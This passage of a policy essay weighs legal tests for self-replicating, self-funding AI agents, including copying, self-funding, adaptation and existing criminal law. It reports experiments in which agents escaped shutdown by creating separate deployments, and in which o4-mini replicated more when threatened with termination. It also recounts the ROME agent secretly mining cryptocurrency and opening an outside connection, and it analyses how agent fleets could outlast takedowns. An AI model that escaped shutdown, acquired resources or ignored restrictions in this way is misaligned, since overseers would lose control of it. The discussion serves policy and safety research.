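Even with perfect accounts, an agent meets the test only after it has become able to support itself. Under the first draft's 90-day period, the agent in the example could have seven copies before a court could find that the original qualified. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, accepts that some systems capable of ARA might spread widely and do little harm. If a catastrophically dangerous one got out, however, shutting it down could be extraordinarily difficult. A law that applies only after a system has supported itself for 90 days is of little use in that case.

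The usual reply is to test for the ability before release, as Google DeepMind planned to do for its 2024 threshold. The company wanted "early warning evaluations" that a model would pass well before it reached the threshold. The margin was a sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines model size, the amount of training data and improvements in method) or three months of further training. If a model passed them before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause the model's deployment or development, or add other measures to keep it below the threshold. A statute could similarly require developers to show before release that a model, with the best available harness, could not cover its own costs.

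No adequate test of self-funding exists yet. An agent can complete a paid task and still lose money on it, but Qu and colleagues say no comprehensive benchmark measures an agent's revenue and costs together. They leave developing such benchmarks to future work.

A result could also go out of date without any change in the model. If an agent can earn 25 dollars a day and costs 30 to run, its developer could truthfully report that it cannot support itself. If the price of inference then fell by a third, as it easily might, C_inf would drop from 18 dollars to 12, total costs would fall to 24, and the agent would make a profit of 1 dollar a day. The developer could repeat the test, but could not take back weights that were already public. A pre-release test would therefore have to leave a wide margin for cheaper inference and better harnesses, and a wider margin would hold back more harmless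 models.

Google DeepMind no longer uses the threshold. Version 3.1 of the framework (April 2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the risks from automated AI research and misalignment, but does not list autonomy as a separate domain. The company still assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, using early-warning thresholds. A legislator who wanted to require self-funding tests could copy that procedure, but the current framework no longer includes the criterion.

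The other reply is to make self-funding easier to notice and interrupt once agents are running. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (2025) recommends extending fraud detection for cryptocurrency payments to cover rogue AI, and building kill switches into agents or the programs that hold their money. Allen and colleagues suggest spending caps, and "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent's permissions when it suddenly spends much faster than usual. Anyone who wanted an unstoppable agent would leave these safeguards out. Allen and colleagues describe reliably detecting and shutting down such agents, on systems where no one has the authority to intervene, as an open research problem.

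Qu and colleagues argue that regulation will reduce the number of law-abiding deployments but cannot prevent anonymous ones. That is a fair point, but it applies to most criminal law, and not everyone who releases a self-funded agent will be a determined offender. Some will be hobbyists, and some will be companies that lose track of what they started. A law could reach these people by requiring anyone who starts an agent that can hold money to keep a working way to take the money back. This duty would be much easier to check than a break-even condition, because prosecutors would need only evidence that the person had given up control, not the agent's accounts. The duty would not help when nobody can identify the agent's creator, and the authorities would then have to go to the hosting firm.

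The main objection from people who want the law to focus on adaptation is that a self-funding test would treat a lone agent that its hosting firm can shut down in a few minutes the same as one that reopens elsewhere the next day.

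## The case for an adaptation test

An adaptation test would treat those two agents differently. Its supporters think the number of copies and the source of the money matter little as long as someone can switch off the whole operation. In their view, the danger begins when an agent replaces what it has lost. The lone agent that pays for its own hosting would be lawful if it shut down permanently when the provider closed its account.

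*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of advanced AI, makes a strong version of this argument. Once a system can reliably replicate and adapt, shutting down servers and monitoring a model's traffic no longer work, because copies elsewhere keep running. Takedowns would also act as a kind of natural selection, removing the copies that are easy to find and leaving those that hide or earn better to replicate.

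### The race between replacement and removal

Qu and colleagues express the condition for persistence as another inequality:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which a running instance starts new working instances, and λ_takedown is the rate at which hosting firms, police and others remove them. Suppose each instance starts 0.10 new ones a day, or one every ten days on average. Suppose also that takedowns remove 0.07 per instance per day, so that an instance lasts about 14 days on average. The population then grows by about 3 per cent a day and doubles in about 23 days (ln 2 ÷ 0.03).

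That is only the average, and a line that starts from one instance will probably die out. Call the probability of this q. The first thing that happens to the instance is either its removal, with probability 0.07/0.17, or the start of a second instance, with probability 0.10/0.17. If it is the second, the line dies out only if the lines from both instances do, which has probability q². So

q = 0.07/0.17 + (0.10/0.17) × q²

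The solutions are 1 and 0.7, and the smaller one applies when replacement is faster than removal. Seven lines in ten therefore die out even though the inequality holds, most of them within the first month. A line that starts from ten instances dies out only if all ten of their lines fail, which has a probability of 0.7 to the power of ten, or about 0.03.

This is awkward for the adaptation test. If the law applies only after an agent has recovered from a takedown, the authorities may not start work until there are ten instances, when they have lost most of the advantage that chance gave them. A copying test would apply at the second instance. The authorities could still succeed by working faster. If they removed 0.14 instances a day instead of 0.07, the population would halve about every 17 days and, on these assumptions, would always die out eventually.

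Money affects whether replication outpaces removal more than the adaptation view allows. An agent that needs 30 days to save for a copy, like the one with the surplus of 6 dollars a day, has a λ_spawn of only about 0.033. At a removal rate of 0.07, its instances would be removed faster than it could replace them, however clever it was. But if nobody is looking for the instances, λ_takedown is close to zero, and even a program that cannot adapt will replicate faster than it is removed.

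### One takedown for everything

The calculation assumes that removals are independent, meaning that losing one instance doesn't make losing the others more likely. A coordinated operation breaks this assumption. Mathematicians study the same situation in biological populations. *Markov branching processes with disasters* (2018) models a population with ordinary births and deaths, plus events that strike everyone alive at once and that each individual survives with a fixed probability.

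Suppose each sweep leaves one instance in ten. Growing at 3 per cent a day, the population needs about 77 days to recover. If sweeps come more often than that on average, it will die out, even though replacement is faster than removal between sweeps. Ten instances had only a 0.03 chance of dying out when removals were independent, but a sweep that leaves nothing ends a population of any size. *A generating function approach to Markov chains undergoing binomial catastrophes* (2021) uses the term "total disasters" for this case.

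Whether anyone can carry out a complete takedown depends on what the instances share. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a fleet of servers that distribute freely licensed videos, pay their own rent in Bitcoin and start new servers when they have money to spare. The fleet can survive the loss of any one server, but every server checks the same code repository once a minute and installs whatever is there without verifying who wrote it, so whoever controls the repository could stop them all with one change. Dogariu and Pouwelse accept this as a risk of the prototype and plan to replace the mechanism with voting. The servers also all come from one marketplace. Such a fleet could replace servers faster than they are taken down for years and still be shut down in an afternoon. Police operations against botnets, which are networks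 of hijacked computers, give the best evidence of how often such a weak point exists in practice.

### Agents that change models

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, explains how an agent built on a private model may survive even if the company that runs the model cuts it off. Agents made with OpenClaw, a popular free program, consist of standard software that anyone can download and a few text files that describe the agent's character and aims. The files total about 50 kilobytes, while the weights of a very large model can take up a terabyte. To replicate, the agent copies the text files to another server, starts the standard software there, and keeps sending requests to a model over the internet. If one provider cuts it off, it can switch to another.

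The post lists four main ways to stop such an agent. The hosting firm can close the server, the model provider can refuse the agent's requests, financial firms can cut off its money, and someone can exploit a security flaw in its software. The author thinks the difficulty would range from simple to very high, and would be highest for an agent that uses an open-weight model on a hosting network that nobody controls. In March 2026 only the most advanced models could keep an agent going for long, so a handful of companies could have blocked most agents, but the author expected that to change as other models improved. The likely harms are scams, spam and wasted computing power, on a scale closer to that of computer viruses than to a catastrophe. These conclusions come from reasoning about the threat, not from experiments, and the author admits that hype makes it very hard to tell how many agents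 have really earned money.

A copying test that defines a copy by its weights would miss these agents. Some might not copy anything and just change providers. An adaptation test would cover them, but a court would have to decide whether the agent that resumed work was the same one that had lost its account. It may have a new server, a different model and text files that it has edited. A wallet or a list of customers might be the only thing that connects it to the earlier agent.

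### Agents under threat of termination

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested whether agents recover when something keeps shutting them down. The researchers, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, ran each agent as one copy of a service on Kubernetes, a widely used program that keeps a set number of copies of a service running across a group of machines. They instructed the agent to keep its service continuously available and to take "appropriate measures" if the number of copies fell, but did not mention replication. An automatic process then kept reducing the number of copies, supposedly to save resources.

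An agent could raise the number again, but the process would only reduce it again. To solve the problem, the agent had to notice this and create a separate deployment that the process did not touch, which Liu and colleagues call an escape. They tested 21 model variants. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, an account of the same experiment, give the number of trials as ten per model. Some of the results were:

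| Model | Started at least one new instance | Created a separate deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion weights) | 80% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 0% |

Fourteen of the 21 variants never escaped. In one trial, the Qwen 2.5 model repeatedly set the number of copies to nine, waited a minute, and found that the number had fallen. One of the successful agents began the same way, with eleven copies, but then created a new deployment instead. Other agents did more than they needed to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once escaped, saw that its old deployment was still shrinking, and created another new one unnecessarily.

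The results support one part of the adaptation view, since copying and recovering turned out to be different abilities. Mistral Small copied itself in every trial but never escaped. A test of copying alone would have rated it above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which escaped more often than any other model.

But the agents lost very little. They kept their permission to create deployments, their access to the model and unrestricted use of the machines, so they could escape with one well-chosen command. They were also following instructions, against the interests of whoever wanted the resources back. None of the models was newer than mid-2025, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. Liu and colleagues used later models for other parts of their report. The success rates are also imprecise, because seven successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 35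 and 93 per cent.

Another finding also rests on small numbers. In a related task about heavy traffic, Zhang and colleagues told agents not to use any of the cluster's resources, and o4-mini replicated in two of ten trials. When they added that the agent would be shut down if it failed, o4-mini replicated in three. They see a worrying tendency to ignore restrictions when survival is at stake, but a difference of one trial could easily be chance, and the Claude models they tested didn't react to the threat.

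### Ordinary software repairs itself

Any company that uses Kubernetes already has software that replaces lost instances without human help. The idea dates back to at least 2003, when Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess argued that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to administer and would have to manage themselves. Dogariu and Pouwelse trace their design to that argument. *Dalek* (2026), which describes an experimental system for agents, reports that a language model took eight minutes to turn a short specification into two running programs. One of them regularly checks on the others and starts a replacement when one disappears.

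Dogariu and Pouwelse's fleet doesn't even use an AI model to make its decisions. Every twelve hours, each server applies fixed rules. If it has less than two days of rent left, it sends its money to the richest server it can find. If it has less than 30 days, it extends its rental. If it could pay for a new server and still keep about three months in reserve, it starts one. In a simulation of 510 days, the fleet lost 190 servers and started 268, and for most of that time it had between 40 and 80 running. The simulated income was unrealistically high, at ten times the rent, partly because the test network lost about half the payments. With 10,000 euros and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers, and the last one expired on day 153.

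A law covering any system that "restores its operation after losing machines" would cover this fleet and most large websites. One way to narrow it is to look at who caused the loss. A company's Kubernetes cluster replaces a crashed copy of a service, but the service stays down when the company deletes the deployment. The law could count only recovery from a shutdown by someone entitled to order it, such as the owner, the hosting firm or a court.

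How the system recovers also matters. The video servers always replace a lost server by renting another from the same marketplace, and if that marketplace closed, they would all shut down when their rent ran out. An adaptive agent would look for a different supplier. A law on adaptation could require that the agent recover by a means nobody had set up for it in advance.

Even then, adaptation would have no natural threshold. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, distinguishes five layers that shape how a long-running agent behaves: its original training, later training to align it with its developer's wishes, its description of itself, its memory, and changes to its weights. An agent adapts a little when it records in its memory that a host has banned it, and a great deal when it retrains itself to avoid bans. Tallam expects control to be hardest where changes are fast, hard to undo and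 hard to see, which are also matters of degree.

METR, the testing organisation, also describes robustness in degrees. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. In a progress report in June, METR (2026) explained that the agents could not have made a deployment withstand a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. A statute would also have to specify the shutdown effort that agents must withstand, because one hosting firm closing one account is a much weaker test than a joint operation by several police forces. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that no single party can enforce a shutdown of agents spread over many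 organisations.

### A staged loss

A legislator could set the effort in advance by requiring a staged test. For example, the law might cover any agent that resumes its former work within seven days of losing its server, hosting account and model access, without human help, in at least half of the trials. *Personality Self-Replicators* proposes several measurements of this kind, including whether an agent can set up and pay for its own hosting and then keep itself running for a week.

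The losses chosen for the test would exclude most ordinary software. A Kubernetes cluster can survive losing a server, but usually not losing the account that all its servers belong to. Cutting off the agent's access to its model as well would show whether it can change providers. The tester could also empty the agent's wallet, which would make the test partly one of self-funding.

The required success rate can be based on how many takedowns the authorities can carry out. If an agent that doesn't copy itself recovers from each takedown with probability r, stopping it takes 1/(1 − r) takedowns on average. An agent with a 50 per cent recovery rate takes two, one with 70 per cent takes about three, and one with 95 per cent takes 20. A threshold of 50 per cent may therefore be too strict for agents that don't copy themselves. However, the formula assumes that r is constant, and an agent that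 learned from each takedown would become harder to stop.

The test would need more trials than Liu and colleagues ran. An agent that fails ten times in a row might still recover in about a quarter of cases. To be 95 per cent confident that it recovers less than one time in 20, a tester would need 59 failures in a row. Each trial could take up to a week, so the trials would have to run at the same time, in a simulated internet with its own hosting firms, model providers and payment services. The result would depend heavily on how strictly the simulated firms checked customers' identities.

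*Personality Self-Replicators* recommends measuring how often agents try to persist, as well as whether they can, across a range of personalities. A developer can test a model with a few harnesses, but it can't test every set of text files that its customers will write. Meanwhile, a good agent for managing servers should easily pass a test of ability, because companies will pay for one that can get a service running again after a supplier fails. Banning agents that pass would remove a useful product from the market. A more sensible rule would make passing the test trigger a duty, such as keeping a shutdown control that works on every instance, or a limit on the number of instances and their total spending.

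Once an agent is in use, a real takedown can replace the staged one. Suppose a court orders a hosting firm to close an agent's account, and a week later the agent is selling the same services from another firm's server. The prosecutor would have to show that it is the same agent and that nobody helped it. The second point would be hard to prove, because an owner who secretly restarted the agent would leave much the same traces as an agent that restarted itself. But an owner who restarted it after being ordered to stop would be violating the court's order, so a prosecutor could charge the owner without proving anything about the agent's abilities.

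## The case that existing criminal law is enough

The quickest ways for an agent to get money and machines are already crimes, such as breaking into a server or opening a cloud account with someone else's card, so prosecutors can often bring charges without waiting for anyone to violate a court order. People who think existing law is enough would therefore leave copying, self-funding and adaptation out of the statutes. A court would only have to decide whether someone took something unlawfully and who is to blame.

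Relying on existing criminal law avoids most of the drafting problems of the other tests. Nobody has to define a copy, estimate an agent's income or stage a takedown. The insurer with a thousand copies has committed no crime, and neither has the student who forgets to register one. The United States takes roughly this approach today. Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that lawmakers have not agreed on a federal framework for AI, so state laws and general-purpose statutes apply to it.

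### What the offences require

These are the offences most likely to apply when an agent obtains money or machines illegally, in simplified form:

| Law | What the person does | What the person must know or intend |
|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fraud offence | Gets into a computer without authorisation, or goes further into it than authorised, and obtains something of value | Knows about the access and intends to defraud |
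| US wire fraud | Uses electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by lying | Intends to defraud |
| US identity fraud | Uses another person's identifying details without lawful authority | Does so knowingly, in connection with another crime |
| US money laundering | Carries out a transaction with the proceeds of certain crimes | Knows that the money comes from crime and, for example, that the transaction is meant to hide this |
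| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Makes a computer do something in order to get access to programs or data | Intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knows that it is unauthorised, and intends to impair a computer or is reckless about impairing one |
| UK Fraud Act, false representation | Makes a false statement | Is dishonest, knows that the statement is or might be untrue, and intends a gain or someone's loss |
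| EU directive on attacks against information systems | Gets into an information system, or interferes with one, without any right to | Acts intentionally |

The first offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, published in govinfo's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, applies to a person who has "knowingly accessed a computer without authorization", and most of the offences that follow also depend on unauthorized access. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime*, the Act protects computers in which there is a federal interest, such as government and bank computers. In practice this includes almost any computer connected to the internet.

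If the offender obtains only the use of a computer, the fraud offence applies only when that use is worth more than $5,000 within a year. The hijacked office server in the earlier example gave an agent $21 worth of computing a day, so the theft would pass $5,000 after 239 days. The Act's other offences, such as damaging a computer, could apply sooner.

In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database, which his department forbade. The Court held that he had not violated the Act because he was entitled to use the database. The ruling matters for agents because many of them misuse machines and accounts that someone has let them use.

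British law deals well with people who delegate their crimes to software. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to anyone who "causes a computer to perform any function" in order to get access they know is unauthorised, even if they have no particular computer in mind. Someone who tells an agent to break into whatever it can find may therefore be guilty without learning which machines it broke into. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a lie told to a machine counts as a false representation, so lying on an application to a cloud company can be fraud even if no employee reads it. The same Act makes it an offence to obtain services dishonestly without paying for them.

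The EU directive, passed in 2013, requires member states to have such offences, but they may leave out minor cases. It also comes closest to a rule about scale. If an offender uses a tool designed for the purpose to interfere with a significant number of systems, the maximum sentence must be at least three years instead of two. This provision was written with botnets in mind, and it depends on the number of machines affected, not the number of copies of the program.

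### United States v. Parks

Cryptojacking, or mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computers without permission, is probably the crime closest to what a self-funded agent might do. Mining means doing calculations that a cryptocurrency network rewards with new coins, so cryptojacking turns stolen computing power directly into money.

Between January and August 2021, Charles O. Parks III of Omaha, Nebraska, used more than $3.5 million worth of cloud computing to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2025). He opened many accounts with two cloud companies under various names and businesses, and persuaded them to give him more computing power. He told one of them that he was building an online training company for 10,000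 students. When the companies asked about his unpaid bills, he put them off.

He therefore earned less than 29 cents for each dollar's worth of computing he used. The scheme made money only because the cloud companies bore the cost, and an agent that paid its own cloud bill would have run out of money doing the same thing.

Prosecutors charged Parks with wire fraud, money laundering and unlawful monetary transactions. They did not need the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act because he had lied to get the accounts and had not broken into anything. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to one year and one day in prison. He had to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz, and the judge postponed setting the amount of restitution.

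The Parks case supports the view that existing law is enough. Parks boasted on YouTube that he had spent ten days writing a "crypto script" and then "didn't work the rest of the year". It was no defence that his software did most of the work. He would still have been guilty if he had used an AI agent that also invented the training company and answered the cloud companies' questions, as long as he meant it to get computing power by lying.

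The case also shows how slow a prosecution can be, since the sentence came four years after the mining stopped. The cloud companies could close the accounts much sooner, but a conviction that late would do little about an agent that kept opening new ones in the meantime.

### An agent that mined without instructions

ROME is an agent that writes and runs code, built by a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks many times and is rewarded for success. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, reports that early one morning during this work, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

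The researchers first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, and their times matched the team's records of when the agent was running commands. Without being instructed to do either, the agent had used some of its training hardware to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have given someone there a way past the firewall.

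This is the team's own account. *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to Axios's request for comment. Its headline also overstates the evidence. The team did not report that ROME had copied itself or paid for anything, and its description of the incident doesn't include the amount mined or the recipient of the coins.

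The researchers wrote that the mining had created "clear legal and reputational exposure", but it is hard to find anyone to charge. Chinese law would probably govern the real case. If the same thing happened in the United States or Britain, a court could not try the agent, because it is not a legal person. The researchers built the agent but neither requested the mining nor knew about it, so they lacked the knowledge or intent that the offences require. They were also entitled to use the hardware. If the company complained that the agent had wasted its money, it would be the victim.

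Someone outside the team might still be guilty of an ordinary computer crime if they had planted instructions in the training material or arranged to receive the coins. The records show that the agent issued the commands, but they may not show why. An employee mining in secret would also have a good reason to blame the agent, so investigators would have to start by tracing the coins.

If ROME had mined on a hospital's server instead of its own, the hospital would have had slower computers and a higher electricity bill, and the police would have had a crime report. But the researchers' state of mind would have been the same, so there might still have been nobody to prosecute.

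After the first alerts, the team tightened its restrictions and changed the training. If it had instead carried on as before and the agent had then broken into the hospital, a prosecutor could argue that the researchers knew what they were running. Other developers who have read *Let It Flow* can also hardly claim that nobody could have imagined such behaviour.

### When nobody meant it

Qu and colleagues expect self-funded agents to produce more cases of this kind. An agent told to maximise its revenue may learn by trial and error that spam or phishing pays better than lawful work, and start committing crimes even though its owner set it up for a harmless purpose. They think good safety training would make this less likely but not rule it out.

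Criminal law can already reach owners who commit crimes through their agents. A person who gets a child or a deceived adult to commit a crime is guilty as if they had committed it themselves, and lawyers call the child or deceived adult an innocent agent. A US statute similarly covers anyone who "willfully causes" another to do something that would be an offence if they did it themselves. A court could treat an AI agent as an innocent agent, or simply as a tool like Parks's script. But the doctrine only attributes the agent's act to the owner, who must still have the guilty intention, so it doesn't help with ROME.

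Recklessness is a lower standard than intent. In English law a person is reckless if they are aware of a risk and take it when it is unreasonable to do so. An owner who tells an agent to make money by any means, gives it access to hacking tools and leaves it unsupervised for a month might well be reckless. However, the existing offences mostly apply recklessness to the consequences of a break-in, not the break-in itself. Under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act, a person can be guilty if they are reckless about impairing a computer, but only if they know that the act is unauthorised. The comparable US offence covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage.

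American courts also treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided finding out. This rule would help prosecute an owner who switched off the agent's logs to avoid seeing them, but not one who never thought about the matter.

Parliament or Congress could close part of this gap with a short amendment making it an offence to run an agent while reckless about whether it will commit computer crimes. This would be a new rule, but it wouldn't need a definition of replication or self-funding. It would be easier to apply to experienced developers than to ordinary customers, who may have no idea what their agent could do. A negligence standard would apply to those customers too, but it would make a careless purchase a crime.

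Companies are easier to find than individuals, and the law already makes them answer for other people's crimes. In the United States, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work at least partly for its benefit. In Britain, since September 2025, a large organisation commits an offence if an employee or someone else acting for it commits fraud for its benefit and it lacked reasonable procedures to prevent it. The EU directive makes a company liable when poor supervision allows a person under its authority to commit one of the directive's offences for the company's benefit.

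Each of these rules requires a person to have committed a crime, and an AI agent is not a person. The British offence would still be easy to adapt. A statute could make a company liable if its AI agent did something that would be fraud if a human had done it, unless the company had taken reasonable precautions. OpenAI's definition of "loss of control" uses a similar test. Such a law would work for Alibaba or an insurer, but not for an agent released anonymously.

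Victims can also sue. Civil courts do not usually require proof of intent. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability suit against a chatbot's developers to go ahead after a teenager's suicide. The hospital in the example could sue the research team for negligence. It would still need someone to sue, and Qu and colleagues warn that agents may keep operating after their owners have lost interest or lost control. Agents that create offspring and change their own strategies make it harder to trace a harmful act to one person's decision.

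### Taking the money

If no defendant is available, the authorities can sometimes seize the money. In the United States, the government can bring a civil case against the property itself and win by showing that the property is more likely than not the proceeds of crime. In Britain, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 lets the authorities recover property obtained through unlawful conduct even if no one is convicted.

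These forfeiture powers work well when nobody can identify or arrest the thief, but they may work less well if there never was one. If every relevant offence requires a guilty mind and no person had one, the money in the agent's wallet may not be the proceeds of a crime. In practice the government would probably win anyway, because an owner has to come to court to contest a forfeiture, and an agent cannot. That is not a very satisfactory basis for a policy, though, and the authorities would still need the key to the wallet.

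Qu and colleagues discuss the more direct solution of giving the agent a limited legal personality, as the law does for companies. Their reason is that injunctions, audits and compensation need a stable target that can hold assets and bear duties. A court could then fine the agent or order it to stop, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond, a sum deposited in advance to pay for any harm. The agent would not gain the rights of a human being.

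Requiring a bond would also give someone a reason to watch what the agent did. If the law required 10,000 dollars, the agent in the earlier example, with its surplus of 6 dollars a day, would need more than four and a half years to save the money, so someone else would have to put it up. Insurance would work similarly, because the premium would add to the agent's running costs and the insurer would want to know whom it was dealing with.

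Qu and colleagues recognise the danger that people would use the agent's legal personality as a shield against liability. A fraudster could set up an agent with 50 dollars in its wallet, let it cause a million dollars of damage, and leave the victims with only the agent to sue. This is why the compromise described earlier targets the agent's funds but keeps the people behind it liable. The Ohio bill on AI property would rule out legal personality altogether, but it would also give victims someone to sue by making the responsible person the owner of the agent's assets.

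A bank or a payment company could refuse to open an account without proof of a bond, but a stranger who pays the agent directly in cryptocurrency is unlikely to ask for one.

### Honest earnings

All these answers apply only if the agent has done something unlawful. The lone agent that does small programming jobs and pays its hosting bill with the earnings has committed none of the offences in the table, and neither has its owner. This is still true if the agent has no sponsor and rents a second server with its surplus earnings.

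The law is less clear if the agent lies about what it is. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions of a painting contractor who had won public contracts by lying about his suppliers, although the state got the painting it had paid for. By that reasoning, an owner who has an agent pose as a human freelancer, or rent servers under an invented name, could be guilty of wire fraud even if every customer is satisfied and every bill is paid. The lie would have to matter to the other side. The owner would also have to know about it, so an agent that chose the false name by itself would raise the same difficulty as ROME.

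An agent that is open about being an AI avoids even this. People who think existing law is enough consider that the right result, because the agent harms nobody and the law should leave it alone until it does. Criminal law usually waits for a crime or an attempt, even when a person has the means to commit one.

The reply depends on how much harm the delay would do. On the optimistic figures used earlier, an agent that saved up to copy itself would have seven copies after 90 days, all paid for lawfully. If one of them then turned to phishing, the police could not act until there were eight agents, perhaps with eight hosting firms. The delay would hardly matter if such agents are rare and easy to shut down.

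### What the AI Kill Switch Act would add

Some members of Congress want a power to stop an AI system without first finding a criminal. On 23 July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The bill would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, cut off users or suspend particular accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a "covered incident", which means one of the following outside structured testing:

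- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting access to its own weights without authorisation.

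None of these requires a guilty mind. A lack of human intent, which would defeat most of the criminal charges above, is part of what triggers the order. The bill creates no crimes. A company that broke the general rules could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A company under an order could ask the Secretary to reconsider it within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime, and could then go to a federal appeals court. The company would carry out the shutdown itself, and the government would not get direct access to its servers, according to the news agency Anadolu.

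The thresholds limit all this to the largest companies. The bill covers an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also operate the system, offer it to others, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The agent that earns $36 a day falls far short of the revenue threshold, and about 38,000 agents like it would have to work for a year to earn $500 million. The bill probably would not have covered ROME either, since a model still in training has no revenue from the previous year.

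The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year, taking into account how companies make their weights available and the burden on small businesses, so the thresholds could change. But even if they were much lower, the bill would not treat an agent earning money on its owner's instructions as a loss of control, because the agent would be pursuing an intended goal. Neither copying nor self-funding is among the bill's triggers.

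Critics doubt that the bill would work even for large companies. In *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (Reason, 2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the government was very unlikely to be able to use the bill quickly against a cyber intrusion. He also feared that companies would do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said in a statement that the bill closes a gap, because no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Criminal law was never meant to fill that gap, which is separate from the problem of the missing defendant.

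The bill has not become law. On 26 November 2026 it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), saw support for mandatory kill switches in both parties but thought divided government made the timing and scope of any law uncertain. House Republicans have also proposed narrower measures, including a bill described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* that would help federal agencies detect and shut off AI agents on their own networks, but not agents elsewhere.

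If the Kill Switch Act passed, it might still affect a small self-funded agent indirectly. An agent that rents a model from OpenAI or a company of similar size needs an account there, and the Act would require the company to be able to suspend any account that the company or the Secretary identified as breaking the law or the terms of service. An agent running an open-weight model on a server it rents has no such account.

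## Which of the needed abilities AI agents have

An agent that runs an open-weight model on its own rented server needs several abilities, and a legal test is most informative if it is based on the one agents find hardest. If nearly every model could copy itself but hardly any could obtain a machine, an unapproved copy would be weak evidence of danger, much weaker than an agent obtaining its own machine. Supporters of a self-funding test assume roughly this, but the best tests of AI agents from 2025 found nearly the opposite, though there are reasons to be cautious about that result.

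### RepliBench

The most thorough set of tests is the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025). The Institute's researchers adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers use to work backwards from an accident to everything that would have to happen first, and applied it to an AI agent copying itself across the internet. They identified four abilities, or domains, and divided them into 20 task families and 86 individual tasks (the Institute also gives the number as 65).

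| Domain | Example of a task | Results in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures of various strengths | Struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud company, including simulated email and text-message checks | Good at renting suitable machines and making cryptocurrency payments; some success at persuading simulated people to give money; no success at an identity check |
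| Replicating onto computing power | Install copies across a network of machines, after which each copy has to do the same | Weak |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines, to a fixed specification | Weak; struggled to set up lasting deployments from scratch |

The Institute tested seven models in a sealed environment, with simulated payment firms and cloud companies where possible, and published results by domain for the best five. The best model, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored over 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest variants of nine families.

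These scores are easy to misread, because they use a measure called pass@10. In its usual sense, this is the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

This reaches 50 per cent when p is about 7 per cent, so a model can "pass" a task that it fails about 13 times out of 14.

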